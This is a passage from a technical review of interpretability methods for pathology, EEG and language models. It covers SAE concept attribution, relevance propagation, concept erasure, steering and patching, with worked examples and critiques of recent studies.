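To check their explanations, Lazard and colleagues chose seven tasks for which pathologists already know the answer. Five separate types of cancer, such as clear-cell kidney cancer from two other kinds. The other two involve molecular classes with a known appearance: basal-like breast cancer, and colorectal cancer with microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair). All the slides came from TCGA. For eleven classes, they compiled reference descriptions from the literature, which a pathologist then edited.

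They averaged each phrase's contribution over all the slides. GPT-5.2 turned the resulting list into an explanation of one to three sentences, then compared it with the reference. Precision is the share of statements in the explanation that match the reference, recall is the share of reference features that the explanation covers, and F1 combines the two. They also scored the ranked list of phrases directly, using nDCG@10, where 1 is a perfect top ten.

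| How phrases are scored | F1 of explanation | Score of ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Cosine, every patch | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| SpLiCE, every patch | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| SpLiCE, pooled slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With the large vocabulary, cosines did no better than chance (p = 0.58). Keeping only the 25 highest cosines for each patch raised F1 to 0.31, so shortening the list explains much but not all of the gain.

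A language model that grades explanations it wrote itself might be too lenient, especially since it was instructed to be generous. However, a pathologist graded 47 explanations by the same rules, and the pathologist's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's. The writing step is a greater concern, because GPT-5.2 might guess the cancer from a few phrases and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge. The ranked lists avoid this problem, and they also scored far above chance.

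Some of the mismatches behind the F1 of 0.50 are not errors, because the references describe typical cases in general terms, the explanations are often more specific, and a cohort may not contain every feature in the reference. Others are real errors, most often phrases that don't apply to the organ. The vocabulary also lacked some reference terms, and adding them raised F1 by 5 points on average and by 22 points for liver cancer.

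The choice of encoder made an even bigger difference. CONCH and MUSK, another image-and-text model, both supported good classifiers, with mean AUCs above 0.86, but their explanations scored only 0.22 and 0.27, compared with 0.50 for PathGen-CLIP-L. Evidently, an image embedding can contain enough information for a classifier to make a diagnosis without being close to the text embeddings of the right words.

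These scores measure whether an explanation agrees with the textbook, not whether it matches what the classifier uses. If a head distinguished two lung cancers by scanner tint, a faithful explanation would score 0, and one that listed the textbook features would score 1. The scores on CPTAC slides have the same limitation. For the lung classes, they were about as high as on TCGA or higher, but for basal-like breast cancer they fell from 0.52 to 0.31.

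SCOPE is intended for tasks without a textbook answer. Lazard and colleagues tried 35 molecular tasks and kept the 26 whose classifiers had an AUC above 0.6, which gave 34 descriptions. The weakest of these classifiers had an AUC of 0.611, so its description explains a classifier that is barely better than guessing.

For head and neck cancers caused by human papillomavirus (HPV), the description mentions small, dark "basaloid" cells and dense lymphocytes, both of which other studies had linked to HPV. It also mentions a "basal cell carcinoma–type pattern", although basal cell carcinoma is a skin cancer. The vocabulary excludes diagnoses, so GPT-5.2 probably added the phrase itself.

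### Relevance propagation through a vision transformer

SCOPE's arithmetic is simple because the head is linear after pooling. Tracing a prediction back into the encoder is harder because a vision transformer has dozens of nonlinear steps. Muench, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images*, for a model that predicts gene activity at each location in colorectal cancer. They used tissue from HEST-1k, a collection that pairs H&E images with spatial transcriptomics. They then used the predictions to sort tissue into iCMS2 and iCMS3, two subtypes that differ in the gene activity of the tumour cells. The weighted F1 was 0.872 for individual locations, 0.819 after aggregation, and 0.770 on colon cancers from TCGA.

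Their attribution method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with one output, such as the predicted activity of a gene, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and so on. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer add up to the output. For a linear layer, the rule is

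Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of lower neuron i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in upper neuron j, and R is relevance. The usual implementation adds a small number ε to the denominator, because the shares would become very large if zⱼ were near zero.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, both equal to 1:

1. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) = 1.
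2. The output is h₁ + 2h₂ = 6, so h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and h₂ receives 2.
3. A function such as ReLU, which acts on one neuron at a time, passes relevance back unchanged.
4. The 4 from h₁ splits into 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The 2 from h₂ splits into −2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.
5. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 1 and x₂ has 5, which add up to 6.

Attention layers need a further rule. A token's new vector is a weighted sum of vectors from all the tokens, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and the weights Aᵢⱼ also depend on the tokens. A simple rule treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the vectors vⱼ, so a token that affects the output only by redirecting attention receives none. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published rules that also pass relevance through the attention weights. Achtibat also co-wrote the colorectal study.

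*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to do all this in a single backward pass, by multiplying each input by a modified gradient. This takes much less computation than sampling coalitions for Shapley values. The pass can also stop at an inner layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this to measure the relevance of attention heads, and one can likewise stop at the layer where an SAE takes the embedding as input.

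Relevance still differs from the effect of removal. If we set x₂ to zero in the example, h₁ falls to 3 and h₂ to zero, so the output falls by 3, from 6 to 3, although x₂ had a relevance of 5. The rule divides the output as if h₂ could fall below zero, but ReLU prevents that. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about such disagreements.

### Activation-based and relevance-based concepts

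A relevance heatmap of one image doesn't identify concepts, so Muench and colleagues added a relaxed archetypal TopK SAE. Each of its directions has to lie close to a weighted average of real data points. This constraint should make its dictionaries more consistent across training runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

They compared concepts based on activations with concepts based on relevances. A feature's activation on a patch is the same whichever gene the model predicts, but its relevance depends on the gene. Suppose a patch of colon has an activation of 5 for smooth muscle and 1 for lymphocytes, and the head for an immune gene gives these features weights of 0.1 and 2. Smooth muscle has the higher activation, but its relevance is only 0.5, compared with 2 for lymphocytes. For a muscle gene, smooth muscle could have the higher relevance.

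Muench and colleagues report in their abstract that relevances provide "a more direct link" between tissue morphology and the predictions than activations do. The abstract gives no figure for the difference. The claim is plausible but close to true by definition, because relevance divides the prediction among concepts, while activation doesn't involve the prediction. A more demanding comparison would delete the top concepts by relevance and, separately, the top concepts by activation, and measure which deletion changes the predicted gene activity more.

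Relevance is still very useful in practice because it gives a much shorter list of features to inspect. An activation-based dictionary of colon tissue will contain many features for muscle, mucus and normal glands, too many to inspect when trying to understand one gene. However, the credit a feature receives can differ from its effect, as in the example with x₂, where the credit was 5 and the effect was 3.

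### Clustering inside a classifier for HPV

Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR-HPV*, also find concepts using what a trained classifier has learned, but their concepts are clusters of patches. They trained CLAM, an attention-pooling head, to detect HPV in slides from 102 TCGA patients with head and neck cancer. They call the encoder UNI, but its embeddings have 1,536 numbers, the length of UNI2-h embeddings.

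CLAM first converts each patch embedding into a new vector hᵢ and then pools these vectors. CLEAR-HPV sorts the hᵢ into ten clusters by k-means, which places ten centres and assigns each patch to the nearest. The attention-weighted version minimises

Σᵢ αᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where μ(i) is the centre of patch i's cluster and αᵢ is the patch's attention weight, rescaled to average 1 within each slide. For example, if a cluster contains one patch at 0 with a weight of 1 and another at 10 with a weight of 4, its centre is at 8 instead of 5. Patches with little attention hardly affect the clusters.

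A clinician reviewed the ten clusters and found that five corresponded to recognisable tissue. One contained basaloid carcinoma and was more common in HPV-positive slides. Another contained keratinising carcinoma, in which the cells produce keratin as skin does, and was more common in HPV-negative slides. Both associations were already known.

Qin and colleagues then represented each slide by the fraction of its patches in each cluster. Their classifier adds up the fractions for the clusters that were more common in HPV-positive training slides and applies a threshold to the sum. They compared clusters made from CLAM's vectors with clusters made directly from the encoder's embeddings.

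| Basis of the prediction | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM itself | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| Clusters of encoder embeddings | 0.847 | 0.709 | 0.714 |
| Clusters of CLAM's vectors, unweighted | 0.889 | 0.749 | 0.684 |
| Clusters of CLAM's vectors, attention-weighted | 0.843 | 0.784 | 0.715 |

They conclude that clustering the encoder's embeddings gave reasonable scores but "did not reveal coherent morphologic structure". The table supports the claim about scores, and the encoder's clusters did about as well as the attention-weighted ones. The standard deviations of the AUCs over ten folds ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, so the differences between the rows mean little.

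The second half is based mainly on how strongly each cluster belongs to one class, and the encoder's clusters were more mixed by this measure. But a cluster can be mixed by class and still be coherent as tissue, like the features that *Histoscope* wrongly labelled polysemantic. Clusters of CLAM's vectors also have an advantage on this measure, because CLAM learned those vectors from the HPV labels.

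Attention adds to this advantage. The clusters of CLAM's vectors separated the classes only modestly when every patch counted equally, but clearly when Qin and colleagues weighted the fractions by attention. If basaloid tissue covers a tenth of a slide and each of its patches has a weight of 5, its weighted fraction is 50%, which reflects CLAM's attention more than the make-up of the tumour.

So the finding is stronger evidence that a head's own space is aligned with its task than that raw embeddings lack coherent morphology. Testing the second claim would require showing pathologists panels from both sets of clusters without telling them which set each panel came from.

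The comparison with CLAM also doesn't measure whether CLAM and the cluster classifier agree on individual slides. Qin and colleagues compute a "recovery score" from the distance between two lists of overall results, such as accuracy and recall. If the two classifiers each misjudge one positive and one negative slide out of the same ten, but different ones, their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are identical even though they disagree on four slides.

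On CPTAC, where every tumour was HPV-negative, CLAM classified 70.4% of slides correctly and the unweighted cluster classifier 89.6%. Qin and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness. It also means the two disagreed on at least 19% of the slides, so the clusters can't fully explain CLAM's predictions there.

This is because the cluster classifier uses the HPV labels, not CLAM's output, to learn which clusters matter. With a linear final layer, summing aᵢ(w·hᵢ) over the patches in a cluster would instead give that cluster's exact share of CLAM's score, with almost no extra computation.

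### Generating hypotheses and auditing models

These gaps between explanation and model may not matter much to researchers who want to learn about tissue. Lazard and colleagues treat SCOPE's descriptions as hypotheses until someone validates them outside the model. They suggest that experts grade the proposed features on a new cohort and test whether the grades are associated with the class. SCOPE's phrases are standard terms, so pathologists could start grading immediately.

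Such a test doesn't involve the classifier. Whether the hypothesis is right depends on whether basaloid cells are more common in HPV-positive tumours, not on whether the head used them. On this view, an experiment on the model would be unnecessary, and the explanation only has to produce leads that are worth a pathologist's time. SCOPE's results on known cancers suggest that it can.

Researchers have used attribution in this way for some time. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022) describes how Seegerer and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a model that predicts oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer. Stroma counted towards a positive result, while lymphocytes and high grade counted towards a negative one. According to the review, these observations needed a larger study, which is the right next step for a claim about tumours.

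The argument is convincing for discovery, provided the new slides come from different hospitals. SCOPE and CLEAR-HPV both link basaloid cells to HPV, but they both used TCGA's head and neck slides, so any peculiarity of that collection could affect both results.

Confirming the hypothesis doesn't tell a hospital whether the HPV classifier it already runs is safe. Suppose most of the HPV-positive training slides came from one scanner and the classifier learned to recognise that scanner's tint. Pathologists could confirm in a thousand new patients that HPV-positive tumours are basaloid, and the classifier would still fail when the hospital replaced its scanner. The confirmation might even make matters worse, because the explanation would look medically sound.

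The methods are also poorly suited to detecting such a shortcut. SCOPE's vocabulary excludes terms that don't describe morphology, so it probably has no phrase for a scanner's tint. The tint's contribution would go into ρ or, as with the plasma cells in the example, be attributed to the phrase with the most similar embedding. Some of the slides pictured in *CLEAR-HPV* have blue pen marks from clinicians, which Qin and colleagues tell readers to disregard. That is reasonable advice for someone studying the tissue, but an auditor would want to know whether the marks affect CLAM's predictions.

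One could instead deploy the version of SCOPE without ρ, whose score depends only on the amounts of the phrases. An auditor would then know that the amount of "clear nucleus" affects the score. But PathGen-CLIP-L gives "clear nucleus" almost the same embedding as "corp rond", a type of abnormal skin cell, so the auditor still wouldn't know what in the tissue had changed the score.

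## What it takes to show that a model uses a concept

Attribution can suggest that an HPV classifier relies on basaloid cells, but the credit it assigns to a concept can differ from the concept's effect on the score. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the concept and run the model again. "Causal certification" describes the goal of showing, by controlled intervention, that a model's output depends on a concept. There are several ways to intervene, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, even in a case simple enough to work out by hand.

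### Tumour density and dark staining

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, a for tumour density and b for dark staining. Across all patches, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because dense tumour contains many nuclei and haematoxylin stains nuclei dark. The head computes 2a, so it outputs 2 for a patch where a and b are both 1.

By construction, this head doesn't use staining. Yet a probe can read staining perfectly from the embedding, and staining correlates with the output at 0.9. A second head that computes 2b would use only staining, and it would also output 2 on this patch. A good test should distinguish the two heads.

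| Result for staining | Head computes 2a | Head computes 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | perfect | perfect |
| Correlation with the output | 0.9 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in output when b is set to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in output after linear erasure | 1.8 | 2 |

Only the interventional Shapley value and setting b to 0 clearly separate the heads. The other numbers are also correct, but they measure different things.

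### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Both versions use Shapley's formula. They differ in the payoff they assign when only some of the inputs are known.

The conditional version averages the output over patches that share the known values. If a and b follow a joint normal distribution, patches with b = 1 have an average tumour density of 0.9, so the average output is 1.8 when only staining is known. It is 2 when tumour density is known, with or without staining, and 0 when neither is known. Staining therefore adds 1.8 if it is known first and nothing if it is known second, for an average of 0.9. Tumour density adds 2 if it is known first and 0.2 if it is known second, for an average of 1.1.

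The interventional version sets b to 1 and draws a from all patches, whatever their staining. The average of a is then 0, so staining alone has a payoff of 0. Staining adds nothing whether it is added first or second, so it gets a value of 0 and tumour density gets the full 2.

The conditional value measures how much staining reveals about the output, while the interventional value measures how the head responds to staining. The conditional value still satisfies the axiom that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, because learning the staining changes the expected output. It is a reasonable choice for predicting the output from partial information, but showing that the head uses staining requires the interventional value.

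A drawback of the interventional version is that it evaluates the head on combinations that rarely occur. It might pair a staining of 1 with a tumour density of −1, which is more than four standard deviations below the average for patches that dark. This isn't a problem here, because a linear head responds to a in the same way everywhere, but a nonlinear head's output on such a patch could be almost anything.

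### Ablation and erasure

Ablation sets a feature or region to zero or another baseline. If we set b to 0, the patch becomes (1, 0) and the 2a head still outputs 2.

Erasure aims to remove all information about a concept from the whole embedding. Most methods remove only linear information, so that no linear probe can recover the concept. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, describes LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, as the state of the art for linear erasure. LEACE rescales and rotates the embedding so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the directions that covary with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. In the example, this amounts to subtracting whatever staining predicts from each number:

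a′ = a − 0.9b

b′ = b − b = 0

The patch (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0), so the output of the head that computes 2a falls from 2 to 0.2. LEACE has to change a because a probe could otherwise estimate staining from tumour density.

The drop therefore shows that the head uses something correlated with staining, in this case tumour density itself. The edit also leaves a′ with a correlation of only 0.44 with the true tumour density across patches, so even a sound tumour detector would fail after someone "erased" staining.

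The result also depends on the patches used to fit the eraser. If we chose dark and pale patches with the same range of tumour densities, so that a and b were uncorrelated, LEACE would leave a unchanged and the output would stay at 2. Balancing the patches this way makes erasure a much fairer test.

A small drop after erasure doesn't prove that the head ignores the concept, because erasing nonlinear information remains an open problem, as Saillenfest notes. Suppose the embedding had a third number equal to b² − 1. If b were normally distributed, this number would be uncorrelated with b, so LEACE would leave it in place, and a head could still use it to detect unusually dark or pale patches.

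Simple counterfactuals have the same problem with correlated concepts. According to Saillenfest, the simplest way to move an embedding from one class to another is to shift it by the difference between the class averages. Dark and pale patches differ in tumour density as well as staining, so a shift that lowers b by 2 also lowers a by 1.8. The patch (1, 1) becomes (−0.8, −1), and the output of the 2a head changes from 2 to −1.6, even though this head ignores staining.

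Setting b to 0 isolates staining but produces an unusual patch, since only about 2% of patches with a tumour density of 1 have staining that low. LEACE and the class shift produce ordinary patches, but with less tumour. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, almost no real patch would look like (1, 0), and it would be very hard to change staining alone without leaving the range of real tissue.

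### The causal concept effect

Another approach defines the intervention in terms of the process that produces the input. Goyal and colleagues introduced the causal concept effect in 2019:

effect = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and E is an average over inputs. The expression do(c = 1) means we set the concept to 1, rather than select inputs where it already equals 1.

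Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference between association and causal effect with a classifier that responds only to an animal's colour. 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, so the concept "cat" is strongly associated with the output. But replacing each cat with a dog of the same colour wouldn't change the output, so the causal concept effect of "cat" is zero.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, also define an effect for a single input. They change one concept, keep all background noise fixed, and take the difference between the two outputs. To obtain exact answers, they wrote causal models for three kinds of text, including one for disease detection, and had a language model generate the texts. Changing a concept also changes any other concepts it influences before the language model writes the new version.

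The measured effect of a concept can depend on whether changing it also changes other concepts. Suppose dense tumour causes dark staining. Raising the tumour density by 1 then raises the staining by 0.9, and the output of the 2b head rises by 1.8. Now suppose the correlation arises because the hospital that treats most of the dense tumours also uses a darker stain. Raising the tumour density of a patch then changes neither its staining nor the output. The embeddings, the correlation and the head are identical in both cases, so researchers can't use them to tell which effect is correct. They need some knowledge of how the tissue and the slide were produced, or they have to hold staining fixed and report only the direct effect.

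Toker and colleagues use these effects to grade explanations. An explanation satisfies order-faithfulness, one of their measures, if it ranks changes to concepts in the order of their true effects. This standard is lenient. The conditional Shapley values of 1.1 for tumour density and 0.9 for staining would satisfy it because they rank tumour density higher, even though staining has no effect on the 2a head.

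A laboratory can carry out some of these interventions physically, for example by scanning the same section twice or staining neighbouring sections differently. It can't produce a copy of a patient's tumour with fewer lymphocytes. For most concepts, researchers have to edit the image or the embedding instead.

### Removing an SAE feature

With a sparse autoencoder, we can write the embedding as

z = constant + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e

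where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and e is the reconstruction error. A linear head computes the score S = w·z + constant. If we remove feature j and leave everything else alone, then

z′ = z − fⱼdⱼ

S′ − S = w·z′ − w·z = −fⱼ(w·dⱼ)

Removing a feature changes a linear head's score by minus the feature's activation times the head's weight along the feature's direction. This product is also the credit the feature receives when we split the score into parts, so the credit matches the effect of removal. We can also calculate the change for every feature without running an experiment. This calculation no longer works with attention pooling, because removing a feature from a patch can also change the patch's attention weight.

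Steering raises or lowers a feature by a chosen amount α, which shifts the linear score by α(w·dⱼ) regardless of the feature's activation fⱼ. A feature that never fires on colon tissue could therefore strongly steer a colon classifier, even though it contributes nothing to the classifier's unsteered predictions.

The result also depends on whether the experiment keeps the reconstruction error e. The edit above keeps it. Some experiments instead give the head the SAE's reconstruction without feature j, which discards the error and shifts the score by −fⱼ(w·dⱼ) − w·e. For example, if the feature contributes 0.3 to the score and the error contributes 0.5, the first method lowers the score by 0.3. The second lowers it by 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from discarding the error.

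Researchers who discard the error can correct for this by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. For a linear head, the difference is 0.3 again. For a nonlinear head, the comparison shows how the head behaves on reconstructions, and it may behave differently on real embeddings. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but if the SAE captured only part of a concept, the rest is still in e, so removing the feature may have little effect.

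### Steering against mechanism

Activation patching replaces an internal value with one that the model produced on another input. For example, the 2a head outputs 2 on an image patch with (a, b) = (1, 1) and −2 on one with (−1, −1). Copying a from one patch to the other changes the output by the full difference of 4, while copying b doesn't change it.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use patching to separate two claims that people often confuse: that a feature can control a behaviour when someone changes its activation enough, and that the model's own computation depends on the feature. They tested published SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One of these features fires more often when a question concerns a film, city, song or basketball player that is unfamiliar to the model.

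Steering this "unknown entity" feature raised the rate at which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Che and Li then set the feature at a single word to the 95th percentile of its natural range, and the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at the same word to a value higher than any seen on real questions raised the rate by 12 points. The feature can clearly influence whether the model answers, but the model may rarely or never use it that way.

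They also copied values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. "Installation" copies the value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity one, and "removal" copies in the opposite direction. They report each effect as a fraction of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. A third test, "rescue", disrupts the model at an earlier point, restores the feature, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

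| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The intervals for the unknown-entity feature include zero. The grammar features, which track whether a subject is singular or plural, show that the tests can detect use when it exists.

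The two directions, which are differences between class averages, show why a single test isn't enough. As with the two glands, something can be enough to produce a result without being necessary for it, or necessary without being enough. Llama's results resemble the case where either gland is enough, and Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network may compensate for the removed direction. They count either removal or rescue as evidence that the model uses a concept.

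The method used to set a feature's value also affects the result. Che and Li usually add or subtract the feature's decoder direction, which preserves the SAE's reconstruction error. For the grammar features, they also tried an edit that made the SAE's encoder return almost exactly the requested activations. With this closer match, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The rest of the network receives the edited vector, not the SAE's activations, so matching the activations doesn't guarantee a vector like those the model normally produces.

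### Controls

An intervention therefore needs several controls before its result says much about a concept.

Moving the embedding the same distance in random directions shows how much the output changes under an arbitrary edit. For a linear head with weight vector w, the response to a random direction of length one averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖w‖/√n, where n is the number of dimensions in the embedding. UNI's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so the standard deviation is ‖w‖/32. Exceeding this baseline is a weak test, because an SAE feature lies along a direction in which real embeddings vary, and most random directions don't. Other features with similar activations make a stronger comparison.

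Dose–response tests vary the strength of the edit. If a head uses a concept, even small changes within the natural range should move the output, and reversing the edit should usually reverse the effect. A linear head's output always changes in a straight line with the strength of the edit, so this test is only informative for nonlinear heads.

A specific edit should change the intended concept without changing others. Probes run before and after the edit can test this. LEACE fails this test in the staining example because it also removes most of the information about tumour density. The edit should also affect the intended output more than unrelated ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, so their role remains unclear.

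Removing a concept from one place can have little effect even if the model uses it, because the same information may remain elsewhere. In one of Che and Li's experiments, removing a direction associated with refusing instructions at one layer and one word lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at all layers and words lowered them by 45. A similar problem arises if we edit only one of several suspicious patches on a slide. Researchers should therefore also remove the concept from all patches, along with any other features that track it.

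Held-out data matters even more here than for correlations with cell counts, because researchers choose a layer and a strength as well as a feature. Patients from another hospital make the best test, because a correlation may hold only in the original data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that fires on male doctors could represent "doctor" or "man", and only text that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which.

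Realistic inputs are the hardest requirement to meet. At a minimum, researchers can check whether an edited activation lies within its natural range and whether the edited embedding has close neighbours among real patches. Che and Li warn that even when each feature has a natural value, the combination can be a state that no real input would produce.

### Diagnosis directions in medical language models

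Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used several of these controls on eleven open language models, three of which had additional medical training. They used hospital discharge summaries to construct a direction for each of 17 diagnostic categories, such as circulatory disease. Each direction is the difference between the average SAE activations inside and outside the category, converted back into the model's coordinates.

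They then asked each model to choose a summary's category and added the direction for the correct answer. They used half of the summaries to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to measure the change in the probability of the correct letter. The probability rose by 0.041 to 0.078 for the five Qwen models but only by 0.001 to 0.019 for the six Gemma models. The intervals for two of the Gemma models included zero.

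The controls included directions built from shuffled labels, directions for the wrong category, random directions of equal size, and the directions that most directly raise the probability of the answer letters. The last control was needed because a "diagnosis" direction might only make the model output "H". The diagnosis directions were nearly perpendicular to the letter directions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate the "chapter-specific" effect by subtracting the effect of random directions from that of the diagnosis direction. For one Gemma model, this effect was 0.033, although the diagnosis direction raised the probability by only 0.0015, with an interval that included zero. Almost all of the 0.033 therefore comes from the random directions, which must have lowered the probability by about 0.03. For MedGemma-4B, random directions raised the probability slightly more than the diagnosis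 direction did, so the chapter-specific effect was −0.003.

The paper concludes that all eleven models causally use the directions. The experiment is good evidence that adding the directions can control the answer in the Qwen family, but this is steering. Showing that the models use the directions would also require removing them or setting them to values taken from real summaries. For seven of the eleven models, the selected steering strength was the largest one tried. The printed prompt may also have affected the size of the gains, since it lists the code range for circulatory disease (390–459) under "sense organs" and shifts the ranges that follow. Part of the steering effect could come from helping the model deal with that contradiction.

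The study also found that, in one Qwen model, probes identified the categories about equally well at most depths, but steering changed the answer probability by 0.283 in the most effective layers and by only 0.022 elsewhere. A layer can therefore encode the categories even where steering has little effect, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

### Erasing 63 features from EEG encoders

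An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Like pathology encoders, EEG encoders learn from large unlabelled collections and pass their output to small heads. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested three EEG encoders on five clinical tasks, including sleep staging and seizure detection. The concepts were 63 standard measurements of the signal, such as the energy in a frequency band, for a total of 945 combinations of encoder, task and measurement.

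For each combination, the researchers trained linear probes on every layer and picked the layer where the measurement was easiest to predict. They removed the measurement from that layer with a simplified form of LEACE, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the drop in performance on test data.

| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and performance falls after erasure | 648 | 68.6% |
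| Present, but no confirmed fall | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not present by the study's criterion | 98 | 10.4% |

If we accept the erasure test, a researcher who treated every successful probe as evidence that the model uses the concept would be wrong in 199 of 847 cases (23%).

The 648 positive results are less certain than they look because the simplified eraser, although it skips LEACE's rescaling step, has the same difficulty with correlated concepts. In the tumour example, it would reduce the output of the 2a head from 2 to 0.11, so the test could easily classify staining as "used". Many EEG measurements are closely related, and several groups of frequency measurements correlate above 0.8. When the researchers added up the effects using only one measurement from each such group, the totals hardly changed. Using one measurement per group prevents double counting, but it doesn't show which member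 of the group the model uses.

To count as used, a measurement also had to cause a larger drop when erased than erasing a random subspace did. For most measurements, the random subspace had six of the 200 dimensions, so on average it would contain only 3% of the variance in the activations. The eraser targets directions that covary with a real property of the signal. These may contain far more of the variance, so erasing them could cause a larger drop just by removing more of it. The study also ran the eraser on shuffled and random targets, but didn't use those results to decide which measurements counted as used.

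The 199 negative results are informative because the eraser also removes correlated information, yet there was still no confirmed fall. They could still be due to nonlinear information that the eraser left behind or to small test sets. The seizure-type task, for instance, had only 105 test samples.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the measurements that passed, and it recovered 79.3% of the encoders' average advantage over random inputs. This shows that the measurements are useful for the tasks, but not that the encoders use them, because the classifier learns from the clinical labels and is never given an encoder's output. On both seizure tasks, a classifier given only the energy in five frequency bands did better than the one given the measurements that passed.

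### Editing the embedding tests the head

The EEG researchers edited an inner layer, so their results depend on how both the later encoder layers and the head respond to the edit. If we edit the final embedding, the results depend only on the head, because the encoder has already run.

This can make a predictor look more robust than it is. Suppose a laboratory switches to a darker stain, which raises b by 1. The encoder partly represents dark nuclei as dense ones, so a also rises by 0.3. The 2a head's output then goes up by 0.6, so the predictor as a whole depends on the stain even though the head ignores b. If we had only edited b in the embedding, we would have found no effect and might have wrongly told the hospital that staining doesn't matter.

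An embedding edit can also exaggerate a problem. The 2b head responds strongly when we change b alone, but if the encoder always changes a and b together, no slide will produce that edited vector.

To test the whole predictor, researchers have to change the slide or its image and run the encoder again, as Vorontsov and colleagues did when they tested their colorectal classifier without colour correction. Embedding edits take much less computation and can change one direction alone, even when no image edit could. An embedding edit can show that the head responds to a direction, but not which changes in real tissue move the embedding along that direction.

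## PICASSO: changing concepts in Virchow2 embeddings

In a June 2026 preprint, *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Chanwoo Kim and five colleagues at the University of Washington and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory changed concepts in pathology embeddings and ran the heads again. Their method, PICASSO, combines a sparse autoencoder for Virchow2 with a network that generates an image of a tissue patch from an embedding. They applied it to heads that detect tumours, predict a mutation and estimate survival, and to one they had deliberately trained to rely on tissue folds. The last experiment is the most convincing because they knew in advance what caused the head's errors.

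### A dictionary for 32 types of cancer

Kim and colleagues cut 11,603 TCGA slides into about 154 million patches and trained the SAE on 80% of them. They put all the patches from a slide in the same split, so the test patches come from slides not used in training. The dictionary has 40,960 features, and a TopK rule keeps the 30 strongest on each patch. *Histoscope* has a slightly larger dictionary but keeps 250 features per patch.

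The SAE takes 1,280 numbers as input, which is half the usual length of a Virchow2 embedding, so it probably reads either the class token or the average of the other tokens. (Elsewhere the preprint gives Virchow2's length as 1,536, which is the length for UNI2-h and presumably a slip.)

Each patch activates 30 features, so the average feature fires on about 0.07% of patches. Around 10,000 features fire on more than 0.1% of patches. The other three quarters of the dictionary fire less often than that or never fire.

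The SAE explains over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. It did better than principal component analysis with 30 components and k-means with 30 clusters, but the comparison favors it. The SAE can use a different 30 of its 40,960 directions for each patch, whereas principal component analysis uses the same 30 directions for every patch and k-means has only 30 possible reconstructions.

Kim and colleagues also ran the heads on the reconstructions of 100,000 samples, which is a more useful check. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, was below 0.01. Moving a patch's tumour probability from 50% to 57% would give a divergence of about 0.01. On average, then, the heads' predictions change little when the SAE drops the remaining variance, although the diagnosis could still have flipped for a few patches.

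Two pathologists named the concepts, first from the patches that most activated each one and then from generated images. Both are apparently co-authors, and the preprint doesn't mention any blinding or report how many concepts they failed to recognise. The names are therefore less well tested than those in *Histoscope*. At least one concept looks like a mixture. It recurs across several cancers and shows sheets of tumour cells "with necrosis or tissue cracks", which combines dead tissue with damage from slide preparation.

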